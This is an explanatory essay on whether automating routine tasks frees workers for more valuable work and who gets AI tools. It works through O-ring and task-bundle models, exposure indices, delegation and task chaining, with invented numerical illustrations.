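# Automating routine tasks to free workers for more valuable work, and who gets the AI tools

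## The argument in two parts and the terms it uses

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do. A common argument for it is that machines take over simple, repetitive tasks, giving workers time for more valuable work. People have made versions of this argument about farm machinery and office computers, and now make it about artificial intelligence (AI). The argument leaves open whether the workers who lose tasks to AI also get AI tools for the rest of their job.

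Take an accounting clerk who spends the morning entering invoices and the afternoon advising clients. Software can do the morning's work. The case for letting it do so has five premises:

1. The clerk has only so many working hours.
2. Routine tasks take up part of them.
3. A machine can do those tasks.
4. The freed time (the hours the clerk no longer needs for those tasks) goes to work that is worth more.
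5. The clerk shares in the gain.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour of data entry is worth $20 to a firm and an hour of advice $60. A clerk's eight-hour day, split evenly between the two, is worth $320. If software takes over the data entry and the clerk advises all day, the firm gets $80 worth of data entry and $480 worth of advice, or $560 before the cost of the software. The extra $240 depends on premise 4, because clients have to want four more hours of advice at the old price and the clerk has to be able to give it. If clients don't want the extra advice, the firm has a half-idle clerk and may decide to keep one clerk where it had two. Premise 5 doesn't follow from premise 4, because the $240 could go to the owner, or to clients through lower fees.

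The second part of the argument is about the clerk's afternoon work, which is advising. AI can help with that too, say by drafting a letter or checking a tax rule, but the clerk may not get the tool. The firm might buy data-entry software for the back office and an AI assistant only for its senior accountants. The clerk would then lose tasks to the software while the accountants became more productive, and the firm as a whole may still gain a lot.

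Each premise can fail separately. The first three look almost trivial, but a firm can also free the clerk's mornings by hiring a temp or dropping reports that nobody reads, which raises the question of when a machine is necessary. Testing premise 4 requires a theory of why the remaining tasks should become more valuable once one is removed, and measurements of how the saved hours were used. Premise 5 concerns pay and employment. The second question requires evidence on who has AI tools, whether those people are the ones losing tasks, and whether beginners benefit from the tools as much as experts do. Proposals for widening access depend on those answers.

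### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who work on automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, where a task is a unit of work activity such as reconciling an account. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, uses an accounting clerk to illustrate this view. Once software takes over the routine bookkeeping, the clerk still handles exceptions, solves problems and talks with clients. Gans warns against treating the bundle as a checklist and crossing tasks off, because the remaining tasks may grow or change character.

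The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They started from what computers do to explain why employers that adopted computers also employed more graduates. They defined a task as routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and as non-routine if people do not understand the rules well enough to write them as code. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We can know more than we can tell" to explain why people can perform tasks without being able to state the rules.

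Routine in this sense does not mean easy. Most adults can read a scrawled cheque or drive across town, and Autor and colleagues classed both as non-routine. Adding up a thousand invoices without a slip is beyond most people and is perfectly routine. Their predictions covered four kinds of task:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Information tasks** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers largely replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers strongly complement workers |
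| **Manual tasks** | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers largely replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

To complement a worker is to make the worker's own effort more productive, as when a thorough search of the literature improves a lawyer's research. The formal version is short:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour and C is computer capital. Computers and routine labour are added together inside the bracket, so an employer will pay no more for a unit of routine work than a computer would cost, and routine pay falls as computers get cheaper. The extra output from one more unit of non-routine labour is β × ((L_R + C)/L_N)^(1−β), which rises with C. An hour of the clerk's advice therefore becomes more valuable as machines do more of the bookkeeping.

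Automation raises the value of advice, but its effect on the clerk's own pay is less certain. Each worker in the model has one level of ability at routine work and another at non-routine work, and chooses the mix that pays best. A clerk who is good at both can switch to advising and may earn more, while one who is quick with ledgers but poor with clients faces a falling wage for routine work and would earn little from advising.

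Autor and colleagues tested the idea on American data from 1960 to 1998, combining a government handbook of job requirements with census and survey samples of workers. On a scale where the 1960 average is 50, routine information work had fallen to 44.4 by 1998, while non-routine work with other people, such as managing and persuading, had risen to 62.2. Industries that computerised faster shifted further. The task shifts could account for 60 percent of the estimated growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. So the tasks under a job title do change, much as assumed in the clerk's case. But the data track industries and occupations, not individuals, so they cannot show that the bookkeeper who stopped doing the ledger was the person who started advising.

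The authors wrote that non-routine information tasks did not "yet" lend themselves to computers. Many now do, because current AI systems learn from examples, so nobody has to write out the rules. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI models were writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers. "Routine" still describes a kind of task, but machines are no longer limited to routine tasks. That makes premise 3 easier to satisfy and premise 4 harder, because the software that enters the invoices may soon be able to advise the clients too.

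### Automation, augmentation and access

Augmentation means that a tool makes a person more productive at tasks they still do. The economic models in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* isolate this case, in which AI raises what workers can produce without taking any task away from them. In a real office, automation and augmentation get mixed together. Data-entry software automates one of a clerk's tasks, but if the clerk then spends the whole day with clients and serves them better, the change looks like augmentation at the level of the job.

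Augmentation does not guarantee that jobs survive either. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) gives the example of a tool that lets each worker produce 10 percent more an hour. If the firm cannot sell more, it needs roughly a tenth fewer workers. If it cuts its price and customers buy a lot more, it may keep everyone or even hire. The outcome depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent, with an elasticity of 1 separating job losses from job gains. Whether developers should steer AI towards augmentation anyway is a separate debate.

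Two further terms come from a 2019 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Displacement is the shift of tasks from people to machines, and reinstatement is the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. A commentary in Project Syndicate illustrates both with American farming, where machines displaced a huge share of the workforce from the nineteenth century on while growing industries needed people for new work, including clerical work. The accounting clerk's job is partly a product of reinstatement.

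Klinova and Korinek summarise evidence from Acemoglu and Restrepo that the two effects roughly balanced in the United States for four decades after the Second World War, and that displacement was then much the larger effect for three decades. They add, and this bears on the second question, that new tasks do little to help displaced workers if those tasks require much more skill or education than the old ones, even if the new jobs are just as numerous.

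The remaining terms describe how close a worker is to the technology:

- Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it.
- Access means having an AI tool available for work, with permission to use it and enough training to do so.
- Adoption is actual use, which can fall short of access.

If software could do or speed up six of the clerk's ten tasks, the clerk's exposure is 60 percent, whether the firm automates those tasks, gives the clerk a software assistant for them, or does nothing. Gans adds that two occupations with the same average exposure can differ a good deal, because exposure may be concentrated in a few tasks in one and spread across all of them in the other. A clerk whose employer blocks AI tools has exposure but no access, and one who has a licence but never opens the program has access but hasn't adopted the tool.

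### Who has made the argument

The first part of the argument is older than AI. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a national commission on automation, which concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) recounts this episode and makes the modern case that automation generally complements the tasks it cannot replace, so progress on one set of tasks tends to raise the value of the others. Autor illustrates this with the O-ring model, in which one failed step ruins the whole product. He thought commentators overstate how far machines replace people and overlook how automation complements the remaining tasks.

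He added, however, that workers are more likely to benefit directly if they supply the tasks that automation complements, and much less likely to if they mainly supply the ones it replaces. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see wages fall. The excavator takes over the digger's task and makes the driver far more productive, so a lot depends, for the digger, on who gets access to the machine and training to drive it.

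The second part of the argument had come up in discussions of AI policy by 2021, when the Centre for the Governance of AI held a seminar on an agenda from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups. In the transcript, GovAI's *Stephanie Bell and Katya Klinova on Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity*, Klinova came closest to the first part when she said "we're not anti-automation", since automation had gone well historically. But she doubted that past success was a safe guide to the present. She also explained that it is hard to tell in advance whether a technology will complement labour or displace it, and complained that any vendor could call a product "worker augmenting", even one that tracks workers' movements and denies them breaks.

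The discussant, Robert Seamans of New York University, came closer to the second question. His surveys of AI start-ups suggested that most were selling products that augment workers, but he saw early signs that the benefits went disproportionately to some workers. Among high-income occupations, greater exposure to AI went with faster growth in jobs and pay, while among low-income occupations it went with slower job growth. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it compares occupations and so cannot show who within them had the tools, and because it describes AI before the current chatbots. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington research institute, have since raised a similar worry that daily work in farming, the skilled trades and in-person services offers a much less direct way to gain productivity from AI.

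The best-known recent version of this argument is Amodei's. At an Anthropic event for the finance industry on 5 May 2026, he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this remainder expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the remark. Amodei credited the idea to recent arguments by the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok. A person who spent a tenth of the day on a task and now spends all of it there can do ten times as much, but there must also be demand for ten times as much. Amodei also said that companies could choose to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, and that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies.

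Amodei had set out the same reasoning four months earlier, in his January essay, and predicted that it would not hold for AI. He described how farmers became more productive as machines took over parts of the job, until machines did nearly everything and people moved to factories. He expected AI to be different because it is faster and covers a much wider range of mental abilities, so the jobs people would move to are exposed as well. His objection about gaps seems the most damaging to premise 4. Human work often survives in whatever a machine does badly, but AI developers measure those weaknesses and train the next model on them, so people may not keep the last 10 percent of the work for long. By June 2026 he was again warning that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar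 bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The May remark is a clear statement of the argument, but it would be a mistake to read it as his settled forecast.

It also leaves "everyone" undefined. In his report on the May event, Lichtenberg gives the example of a large law firm. If AI makes legal services cheaper and demand grows, the partners do well, while the first-year associates lose the document review that used to be their job.

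## How handing one task to a machine raises the value of the others

The accounting clerk's example assumed that an hour of advice was worth $60 regardless of how much time the clerk had for each client or whether the invoices were right. In a lot of real work, both matter. Advice based on wrong figures can be worse than no advice, and a clerk who has all day for clients may serve them better than one who squeezes them in after lunch. Economists describe jobs like this with the O-ring model, which provides most of the theoretical support for premise 4, that freed time goes to work that is worth more. The model also makes it fairly easy to see when the premise fails.

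### Kremer's O-ring model

The model began in development economics. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) tried to explain facts such as the enormous productivity gap between rich and poor countries by looking at production processes in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature. Kremer also gave everyday examples, such as clothes that sell at half price because of slight flaws and a company with an excellent product that can fail because of bad marketing.

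Kremer defined a worker's skill at a task, q, as the percentage of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise wrecks the product, or someone who always knocks 5 percent off its value. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where n is the number of tasks and B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Because the skills multiply, small differences compound. If a product needs ten tasks and each worker has a q of 0.99, it keeps about 90 percent of its value. At 0.95 it keeps about 60 percent.

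Quantity cannot make up for quality within a single process of this kind, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. The better the other workers are, the more a firm gains by improving any one worker, because that worker's q multiplies everyone else's. Kremer used this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

The same multiplication works if one of the colleagues is a machine, so Autor applied the model to automation. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, who had one assistant prepare the canvas and another paint most of the figure, then painted the face and hands himself. In Kremer's model, skilled people belong at the later stages because a mistake there destroys more finished work.

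### One worker with a fixed day

For simplicity, Kremer gave each task to a different worker. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, put all the tasks into one worker's day, so that time spent on one task is time taken from the others. Alex Imas, one of the economists whom Amodei credited, became interested in this model and explained it for general readers with a co-author. Imas and the co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, lay it out as follows:

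- A job has n tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities.
- The worker has h hours. Spending h_s hours on task s produces quality a × h_s, where a is the worker's productivity.
- The firm can rent a machine for any task at a cost of r. The machine delivers a fixed quality θ, and the worker then spends no time on that task.

Since the tasks are all alike, the worker does best to divide the hours evenly. Output before automation is (ah/n)ⁿ. If the firm automates k tasks, the worker has the same hours for only n − k tasks, and output becomes

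θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Rearranging the two expressions shows that output rises if and only if

θ > (ah/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The first term on the right, ah/n, is the quality the worker achieved on each task before automation. The second term is below 1 as long as the worker keeps at least one task. So the machine can be worse than the worker was and still raise output, because the worker now does the remaining tasks better, which is the focus effect. Gans gives the examples of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and can prepare for a difficult negotiation, and a radiologist who hands over routine triage and has more time for diagnosis.

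### An illustration with four tasks

In an invented example, a worker has eight hours and four tasks, and the quality of each task is the hours spent on it divided by 2. With two hours per task, each task has a quality of 1, and output is also 1. The firm can give tasks to machines of quality m, where m = 1 matches the worker's original quality.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output | Output if m = 1 | Lowest m at which this step pays |
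|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.37m | 2.37 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 4m² | 4 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 8 | 4m³ | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | – | m⁴ | 1 | 4.00 |

Automating one task gives the worker an extra 40 minutes for each of the other three. The quality of each rises from 1 to 1.33, and multiplying the three together gives 2.37. A machine only 0.42 times as good as the worker therefore breaks even, before its rental cost. The quality a machine needs to break even rises with each further task automated, because the worker gets better at the remaining tasks. When one task remains, the worker spends all day on it at a quality of 4, so a machine must also reach 4 to break even.

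This is why Gans and Goldfarb say that reasoning task by task is incomplete. Suppose a manager compares the machine with the worker on each task. At an m of 0.5, the machine looks half as good, so the manager rejects it and gives up a 19 percent rise in output. At an m of 1.5, the machine looks better at everything, so the manager automates all four tasks and gets an output of 5.1. Leaving the last task to the worker would have produced 13.5. In both cases, the manager wrongly treats the worker's quality on a task as fixed, when it depends on how many other tasks the worker does.

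A lot hangs on the assumption that twice the time produces twice the quality. That is generous for most work, since few letters get twice as good when the writer takes twice as long. To relax it, let quality be (hours/2) to the power b. At b = 1 nothing changes. At b = 0.5, doubling the time raises quality by about 41 percent, and at b = 0 extra time does nothing. The bar for the first task becomes 0.75 to the power 3b:

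- At b = 1 it is 0.42.
- At b = 0.5 it is 0.65.
- At b = 0 it is 1, so the machine must be as good as the worker was.

If the machine exactly matches the worker, automating one task multiplies output by 2.37 when b is 1 and by 1.54 when b is 0.5, but leaves output unchanged when b is 0. The focus effect therefore depends on how strongly time affects quality in the remaining tasks, which surely differs between preparing a court case and answering a switchboard.

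### Why adoption comes in lumps

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles, even if machines improve smoothly. The table doesn't show this because it assumes machines are free, and bundling appears only when they cost something. With free machines, the firm would automate one task when m passed 0.42 and another when it passed 0.59.

Suppose the rent is 1.4 per task, in units of the worker's original daily output, and m has reached 0.98. Automating one task produces 2.32, which leaves 0.92 after rent. That is less than the original 1, so a firm that tries the machine on one task will conclude that it doesn't pay. Automating two tasks produces 3.84 and leaves 1.04, which is more than the original. The second machine adds more than the first because it multiplies an output that the first has already raised. As m rises, this firm goes directly from automating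 no tasks to automating two.

Other models also predict that the gains from automation come in jumps, but for different reasons. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several in a row before a person checks the result. Small improvements in AI may change little until they cross a threshold, when the cheapest way to organise the work changes abruptly. *Workflows and Automation* assumes that doing one task keeps a worker good at related ones. Automating the first few of these related tasks then adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay in practice, and the larger gain comes from automating the rest. Small pilot projects are therefore a poor guide to a technology's eventual effects, good or bad.

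The largest gain from automating a job may come from automating its last task. Imas and a co-author imagine a firm that would have to spend $10 million to automate one task. If the job has 19 other tasks that only a person can do, the firm still has to employ someone after spending the money, but if this is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage.

### When labour income can rise

Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation, because machines raise the value of the remaining bottleneck tasks, meaning those whose quality or speed limits the value of the whole job's output. For this to happen, the machine must be good enough to raise output by more than its rent, some of the gain must reach the worker, and the firm must still need a person for some of the work.

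In the four-task illustration, suppose m is 1, renting the machine costs 0.5 per task, and competition between employers means the worker receives everything left after the rent. When the firm automates two tasks, output rises from 1 to 4 and the worker's income rises from 1 to 3, but the worker's share of output falls from 100 percent to 75 percent. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution took *O-Ring Automation* as more evidence that labour's share "is unlikely to collapse". That goes further than the published result, which is about labour income rather than labour's share and covers only partial automation.

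What happens as machines get close to doing the whole job is harder to say. Gans warns that the worker's contribution may become more valuable while the firm's alternative to employing the worker improves as well. The illustration can show both at once. If machines are nearly free and m is above 1, the firm does best to automate three tasks and leave the worker on the fourth, for an output of 4m³. Without the worker it could produce m⁴. The difference is what the worker adds:

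| Machine quality m | Output with the worker | Output without | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

The worker's contribution rises ninefold as m goes from 1 to 3, then falls to zero at 4. A reader who commented on Imas's essay drew the same lesson for white-collar workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." The fall could come sooner than in the table, because Kremer's firms can replicate a production process as often as they like. At an m of 2, two fully automated copies already match the output of one process with a worker in it. If the copies are cheap, the worker's high quality on the last task protects them less than the 4.00 threshold suggests.

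Even before that point, the worker may not get the gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that automation targets tasks that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, which makes their wage losses larger. A firm that picks tasks on this basis is automating partly to avoid paying high wages. The threat of automation may also lower wages by itself. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, found this effect even where firms had not adopted the technology, using American survey data and an index of how automatable jobs are. The effect was stronger in labour markets with more union members. This fits a bargaining explanation, in which workers who had won higher pay have more to lose when their employer gains an alternative.

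### What goes wrong when exposure indices add up tasks

An exposure index typically scores each task in a job and takes a weighted average. The best known comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, which counts a task as directly exposed if access to a large language model would cut the time it takes by at least half. Imas and a co-author report that its main finding was that around 80 percent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and roughly 19 percent could see half or more.

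Eloundou and colleagues were clear that this measured what AI could help with, but many readers took it as a forecast of job losses. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a ranking of occupations by exposure as a weekend project, and it went viral as evidence of coming layoffs. He had to explain that a language model had produced the scores as a quick measure of how digital each job was. Economists also make this mistake, according to Autor and Thompson (2026), who say in their lecture slides *Expertise* that the profession "habitually" equates exposure with job loss.

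The indices also differ in which workers they identify as exposed. According to the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the United Nations labour agency, older measures identified lower-paid people in repetitive jobs, while newer ones based on AI's capabilities identify people in analytical, administrative and managerial work.

Gans and Goldfarb's objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the scores. Adding up tasks makes sense if the tasks are separate, so that automating one has no effect on the value of another. If output in the four-task job were the average of the four qualities instead of their product, it would still start at 1, but automating one task and spreading the freed time over the rest would give 1 + m/4. In this additive job, even a very bad machine, with an m of 0.1, raises output to 1.025, while in the multiplicative job it cuts output to 0.24. With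 an m of 1, output reaches 1.25 in the additive job and 2.37 in the multiplicative one. The additive job has no focus effect because the worker's eight hours contribute exactly 1 whatever the machine does.

Some work is probably close to additive. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones assumes an economy with both kinds of job, including "foolproof" ones in which two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent worker. Fruit picking seems a plausible example. An additive index is less misleading for such jobs.

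Gans and Goldfarb conclude that additive indices will overstate displacement in jobs with complementary tasks. In the illustration, exposure climbs in even steps of 25 percentage points as machines take over tasks, while output at an m of 1 goes from 1 to 2.37 to 4, stays there, and drops back to 1. An average could not predict that pattern. But their conclusion also depends on an assumption about customers. If customers would not buy any more output, a firm whose workers each produced 2.37 times as much would need only 42 percent of them. That is a loss of 58 percent, whereas the index, with one task in four exposed, would have suggested a loss of 25 percent.

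Additive indices can also understate the danger to jobs that consist mostly of one task. Imas and the co-author compare a management consultant with a long-haul truck driver. The consultant scores high on exposure but has at least seven or eight distinct tasks, from data analysis to keeping clients comfortable, and help with some leaves more time for the rest. The driver scores lower but spends most of the job driving, so one successful technology could remove nearly all of it. They think people worry too little about trucking and warehouse work. This prediction comes from the model and relies on a judgement about how to divide a job into tasks, since someone could just as well divide driving into a dozen.

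Demirer and colleagues offer some evidence that the arrangement of tasks matters. They combined exposure scores, Anthropic's data on which tasks people use AI for, and information on the order in which workers do the steps. When two workflows had the same share of exposed steps, AI did less of the work in the one whose exposed steps were more scattered. This supports the complaint about averages, though it concerns where firms and workers use AI, not whether the remaining tasks got better. Which tasks are automated also matters, because losing the expert part of a job and losing the simple part can push pay in opposite directions.

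Radiology is a popular example of the focus effect, but a weaker one than it looks. Imas and the co-author note that American regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, and argue that the tools take over routine pattern recognition and free doctors for complex cases and patients. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Willison (2025), drew a different conclusion. The radiology workforce is growing although, as far as Narayanan could tell, nobody has identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI. Rising employment fits both accounts, but if Narayanan is right, it is hard to say which bottleneck task keeps radiologists in work, and the picture of a job as a bundle of tasks may be missing something.

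### Where the model breaks

The basic model's most obvious omission is the time it takes to check the machine's work. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a person has to verify the output of any AI step that stands alone. If checking takes one hour of the day in the four-task illustration, the other three tasks share seven hours, output is 1.59m, and the bar for the first machine rises from 0.42 to 0.63. If checking takes two hours, as long as doing the task did, automation frees no time and the machine has to be as good as the worker was.

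People are also bad at this kind of checking. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) gathers earlier research going back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* in 1983. People pay less attention to tasks a machine is handling, and a systematic review from 2012 found that clinicians defer to automated advice even when it is wrong. In a job where the qualities of the tasks multiply together, a missed error spoils the rest of the day's work, however carefully it was done.

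A second assumption is that the sixth hour of hard work is as productive as the first. Simple tasks may also give the worker a rest. If a day of only difficult cases makes the worker 10 percent less productive per hour, output with one automated task falls from 2.37m to 1.73m. A 25 percent drop would return each remaining task to its original quality and cancel the focus effect. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) models a firm whose labour can become cheaper when it gives people more of a task, so taking work away from them can also make the rest more expensive.

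The worker also has to be able to move to the other tasks and willing to divide the time well. A clerk who is poor with clients, for example, would gain little from spending more hours with them. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) places Gans and Goldfarb among the many papers that assume workers can shift freely between the tasks in their job, and notes that very few models limit this.

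*But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans's follow-up on O-ring jobs, considers workers who put extra, unpaid time into tasks they enjoy. An employer that pays by the hour can set a minimum time for each task but cannot stop workers from exceeding it, so it has a reason to automate the enjoyable tasks. Workers' preferences can weaken the focus effect even when the length of the day is fixed. If the worker in the illustration spends both freed hours on one favourite task, output is 2m instead of 2.37m.

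Finally, customers may have no use for higher quality. Kremer's q is a percentage of the product's maximum value, so it cannot go above 1. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, quality keeps rising with the hours spent, and it reaches 4 in the illustration. Kremer's ceiling is more realistic for some work, because once a payslip is correct, another hour won't improve it. The worker can then use the freed time only to produce more. With three tasks left at two hours each, a unit takes six hours instead of eight, so the worker can finish a third more units. The machine is then worth using if its quality is above 0.75 and somebody wants to buy the extra units.

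## When automation is needed to free time and when other means would do

The focus effect comes from the hours a worker gets back, whether or not automation frees them. In the four-task illustration, a machine that does one task as well as the worker did raises output from 1 to 2.37. Giving the task to an equally capable colleague raises output just as much, before counting the colleague's pay, and so does dropping the task if it never mattered. A firm that wants its skilled people to do more skilled work can therefore give the simple task to a junior colleague, drop it, or supply a tool that helps the worker do it faster. Automation is needed only where these alternatives fail or cost too much.

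### Giving the task to someone else

In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a worker's pay is proportional to the total skill the job requires, and the firm pays that rate for every hour, including hours that need hardly any skill. A professor, for example, earns the same hourly rate for wiping the board as for teaching. This gives the firm a reason to delegate such tasks, but every hand-off between workers takes time.

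One of their numerical examples shows the trade-off with two tasks. The first needs 3 units of skill and takes an hour, and the second needs 1 unit and takes two hours. One worker doing both needs 4 units of skill for three hours, which costs 12. Two specialists would cost 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 if they never had to talk to each other. If the first has to spend three hours handing the work over, they cost 14, which is more than one worker would. Delegation is cheaper here as long as the hand-off takes less than about two hours and twenty minutes.

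How long a hand-off takes depends on where the firm divides the work. A finished design is easy to pass on, but someone who takes over a half-finished job has to work out what the last person was thinking. The professor's board needs wiping mid-lecture, when finding a cleaner would take longer than wiping it. Demirer and colleagues add that AI may shorten hand-offs, for instance by summarising what the previous worker did. Better AI can therefore make delegation, as well as automation, more attractive.

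Some simple tasks are hard to delegate however little an assistant costs. Autor and Thompson give the example of travel receipts. Most professionals keep their own receipts and file their own claims, although this takes no professional skill, because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. An assistant can fill in the form but has to ask what Tuesday's taxi was for. Software needs the same information from the traveller unless it can read their calendar and messages. When a worker can't delegate a task to another person, a machine can take it over only if it overcomes whatever made delegation hard.

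Payment machines at supermarket checkouts freed cashiers to concentrate on scanning and packing. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, Gong and Png (2022) studied a supermarket group in Singapore. At its conventional counters, cashiers scanned and packed the shopping and then took payment, while at its new counters customers paid at a machine. Over 38 days, cashiers at four stores rotated between the two. Customers were bound to move through the new counters faster, so Gong and Png looked at scanning speed instead. Cashiers scanned over 10 percent faster when they didn't have to take payment, and the slower ones gained more. At the conventional counters, scanning 1 percent faster was associated with taking about 0.66 percent longer to handle payment, which suggests that the two tasks competed for the same effort.

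A store could put a second person at each counter to take the money, but that person would stand idle during the scanning. Gong and Png say that supermarkets don't seem to do this, and the two researchers regard automation as essential to the gain. Their experiment can't confirm that automation is essential, because it had no two-person counter. The machine also didn't take over the whole task, since customers now do part of it without pay.

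### Dropping the task or speeding it up

Dropping a task takes the least money and effort, since there is no rent to pay and no output to check. The models of automation described so far leave this option out. Demirer and colleagues hold the list of steps fixed, and in the O-ring model a task that nobody does ruins the product. But offices do have tasks that could be dropped, such as weekly reports that nobody opens. An employer can also fairly easily drop travel receipts, which are hard to delegate, by paying a fixed daily allowance instead, unless a client or tax authority insists on seeing them. Dropping tasks that guard against rare problems is risky, since an account check that finds nothing for eleven months may find a serious error in the twelfth.

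A tool that speeds up a task can free nearly as much time as full automation. If the clerk spends four hours a day on data entry, doubling the clerk's speed frees two hours and quadrupling it frees three, while full automation would free all four. But with the faster tool, the clerk still has to switch between data entry and clients, and the cashiers' results suggest that combining tasks has a drawback in itself.

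The tool may also save no time. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a worker who uses AI for a single step has to prompt it, check the result and try again whenever it fails. If each attempt takes 3.5 minutes and succeeds 30 percent of the time, the step takes 3.5/0.3, or nearly 12 minutes on average. A worker who can do it by hand in six minutes is better off without the tool.

### When the shortage is of people who can do a task

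Freeing a worker's time helps only if a lack of that time was limiting output. A team may instead be short of people who can do a particular task. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, presents two models. In one, AI tools change which tasks workers can do with their existing skills, and workers then move between tasks in response to wages. Productivity in this model is particularly sensitive to tasks that few workers do, which become bottlenecks.

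Suppose each case at an accounting practice needs two hours of drafting and one hour of tax review. The practice has nine staff working eight hours a day, and only two of them can do reviews. Those two can review 16 cases a day, which limits the practice to 16 and leaves the seven drafters with spare time. Software that did all the drafting would leave the total at 16. A tool that enabled one drafter to do reviews, without automating any work, would raise it to 24, with six people drafting and three reviewing.

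Wage inequality in this model depends instead on how far workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks, so better tools can raise productivity while inequality either rises or falls. In the other model, using AI takes specialised expertise. The more workers who have that expertise, the more an improvement in AI raises productivity and the less it harms wage equality. These theoretical results show that a firm can get more valuable work out of its staff without taking any task away from them, but not how many workplaces have a bottleneck of this kind.

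### Why automating neighbouring steps can save more

Using AI for one step at a time has a drawback, because the worker has to check each result before going on to the next. Demirer and colleagues consider what happens if AI does several consecutive steps and the worker checks only the last. They call this a chain. A data scientist might ask for a report, for example, and let AI fetch the data and run the analysis on the way. If the final check takes t minutes and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁ to qₖ, the expected time is

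t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

Adding a step makes failure more likely but doesn't add a check. The numbers below come from their paper, with invented labels and minutes as the unit.

| Step | By hand | One attempt with AI | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering a client's records | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Settling an unclear entry | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Drafting the summary | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

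If the firm considers each step separately, the worker should do the first two by hand and use AI for the third. The three steps then take 35.4 minutes in total. If AI does all three and the worker checks only the summary, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. This is less than half as long, even with almost four attempts on average.

AI does the middle step, even though it usually gets it wrong, because if the worker did that step by hand, the chain couldn't include record-gathering, which takes most of the time. Chaining the middle step with the summary alone would take 14.8 minutes instead of 10.4.

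This saving depends on the assumption that the worker can tell from the summary whether an earlier step went wrong. In the example, the chain skips a separate check of the records that would take 25 minutes. A fluent summary of the wrong records may look fine, so I expect the assumption to hold better for code that either runs or crashes than for bookkeeping. Demirer and colleagues also assume that a long chain takes no longer to check than a short one, though they note that their reasoning still holds if each step adds a little checking time.

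The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, AI isn't worth using, and the worker spends 28 minutes doing everything by hand. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do them in a row, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues makes the same point about teaching. Much of the preparation for a lecture comes in one block that AI could do, while in tutoring the preparation is mixed in with rapid exchanges with the student.

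To test the model, the researchers needed to know the order in which people do their tasks. O*NET, the main American database of occupations, doesn't record this, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. They also used a catalogue of business processes whose steps practitioners had listed in sequence. Data on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude showed which steps AI performs.

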